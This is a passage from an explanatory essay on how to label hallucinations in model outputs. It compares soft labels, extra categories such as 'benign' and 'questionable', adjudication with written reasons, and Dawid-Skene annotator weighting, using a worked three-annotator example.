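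Mickus and colleagues call this correlation "calibration", but it compares only the order of the items. A detector that gave the four sentences probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 would also score 1, even though a probability of 0.04 means that the last sentence is almost certainly fine. Plank lists measures that avoid this problem, such as cross-entropy, which depends on how far the probabilities are from the annotators' shares.

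Three people also give a very coarse soft label, which can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A two-to-one vote is compatible with almost any level of support in the wider population, from about 9% to 99%. If the public is evenly divided over a sentence, three randomly chosen people will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 texts.

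For factual errors, the most serious weakness of soft labels is that they do not distinguish a slip from a difference of opinion. The RNA answer also gets 0.67, because Carla missed the mistake. A detector that assigns a 99% probability to the RNA answer being false will seem overconfident, although it is right. Soft labels make more sense after someone has corrected the slips.

### Adding categories for unclear cases

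Instead of recording the split, a project can give annotators more than two labels. *FaithBench* (2024) has four labels for passages in summaries of articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains the three that are not simply "consistent":

- "Unwanted" means that the article contradicts the passage or does not support it.
- "Benign" means that the article does not contain the information, but general knowledge supports it.
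- "Questionable" means that the annotator could not classify the passage clearly.

The claim about helicase would be labelled benign, since it is true but missing from the reference. This label improves on a yes/no label because researchers can count benign passages as errors when studying faithfulness and leave them out when studying factuality. A label such as "unverifiable" would similarly separate claims nobody could check from claims someone checked and found false.

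"Perfect copy" is harder to label. Anna might choose "unwanted", Carla "consistent", and Ben, who can see both sides, "questionable", so there would be no majority. Adding a middle category also creates a second boundary to disagree about. Instead of deciding whether an exaggeration is a hallucination, annotators have to decide whether it is doubtful enough to be "questionable".

*FaithBench* reports low agreement on both "questionable" and "benign". This may be partly because the researchers picked articles whose summaries often got conflicting results from hallucination detectors. The dataset has ten summaries for each of 75 such articles, and ordinary summaries would probably contain fewer borderline passages. Low agreement on "benign" is a particular concern because that label was supposed to depend on a fairly factual question, yet people evidently differ about what counts as general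 knowledge.

An extra category also works only if annotators notice their own doubt. Carla felt no doubt about "RNA", so she would have labelled it "consistent" under any of these schemes.

### Adjudication with written reasons

An adjudicator can do more with a split vote if the annotators have explained their labels. For "perfect copy", they might write:

- Anna: "False. Cells sometimes make copying mistakes."
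- Ben: "The reference does not say how accurate the copy is."
- Carla: "People say 'perfect' when they mean 'very good'."

Anna and Ben chose the same label, but Anna applied the factuality criterion and Ben applied the faithfulness criterion. If the project measures factuality, the adjudicator doesn't yet know whether Ben thinks the claim is true, so there is one vote on each side instead of a two-to-one majority.

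The adjudicator would first check each reason against the guidelines and ask Ben to judge the claim again. If the guidelines settled the dispute, the adjudicator would correct the label. If not, the project would need a new rule on exaggeration, which someone would also have to apply to earlier items. Keeping the original votes, the reasons and the ruling would let other researchers tell a corrected mistake from a decision about the definition.

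Many projects, including *Halluverse-M^3*, resolve disagreements through discussion, but the final label does not show whether one annotator made a mistake or merely accepted the other's interpretation. Kraus and Kroll point out that discussion and tie-breaking, like majority voting, assume a single true label.

Written reasons take time, and annotators may invent a reason after choosing a label on instinct. A single adjudicator may also just replace the three annotators' opinions with a fourth. This matters little when the dispute is about whether DNA or RNA forms the double helix, because the adjudicator can look it up. But a ruling on "perfect copy" is a judgement, and another adjudicator could reasonably decide the opposite.

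### Weighting annotators by their reliability

Statistical models can combine votes without asking for reasons. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an influential method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and the correct label of each item at the same time. It starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. It compares each annotator with the provisional labels to estimate how often that person flags confabulations and how often they flag sound text.
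2. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a confabulation. These probabilities become the new provisional labels.

The process stops when the numbers hardly change. Suppose the first step gives the following rates, and 30% of all items appear to be confabulations.

| | Flags a confabulation | Flags sound text |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 20% |
| Ben | 70% | 20% |
| Carla | 95% | 5% |

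Anna and Ben flagged "perfect copy" and Carla passed it. The second step asks how likely these three votes are in each case:

- If the sentence is a confabulation: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.00735
- If the sentence is sound: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0266

The probability that the sentence is a confabulation is 0.00735 / (0.00735 + 0.0266), or about 22%. Anna and Ben both flagged it, but Carla's better record outweighs their two votes. In the next round, their flags count mostly as false alarms, which lowers their estimated reliability a little further.

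This is useful when annotators differ in care or knowledge, as long as each has labelled enough items for a stable estimate. The basic method also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, annotators make mistakes independently. If Anna and Ben both lack the same knowledge, the method will count their shared mistakes as two separate pieces of evidence.

The soft label of 0.67 is the share of annotators who flagged the sentence, while the 22% is the probability that the sentence belongs to a true category that the annotators could not see directly. Plank therefore groups models that estimate a true category with majority voting, as ways of reducing variation to one label. If the definition leaves "perfect copy" open, there is no true category for the 22% to refer to.

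The method can also penalise an annotator for holding a minority view. Suppose another careful annotator, Dora, accepts exaggerations that her two colleagues flag. They will outvote her each time, so the model will estimate that she misses many confabulations. Her votes on plain factual errors will then count for less, although she finds those as often as her colleagues do. To avoid this, a project could estimate reliability only from items that its guidelines settle, and handle the exaggerations separately.
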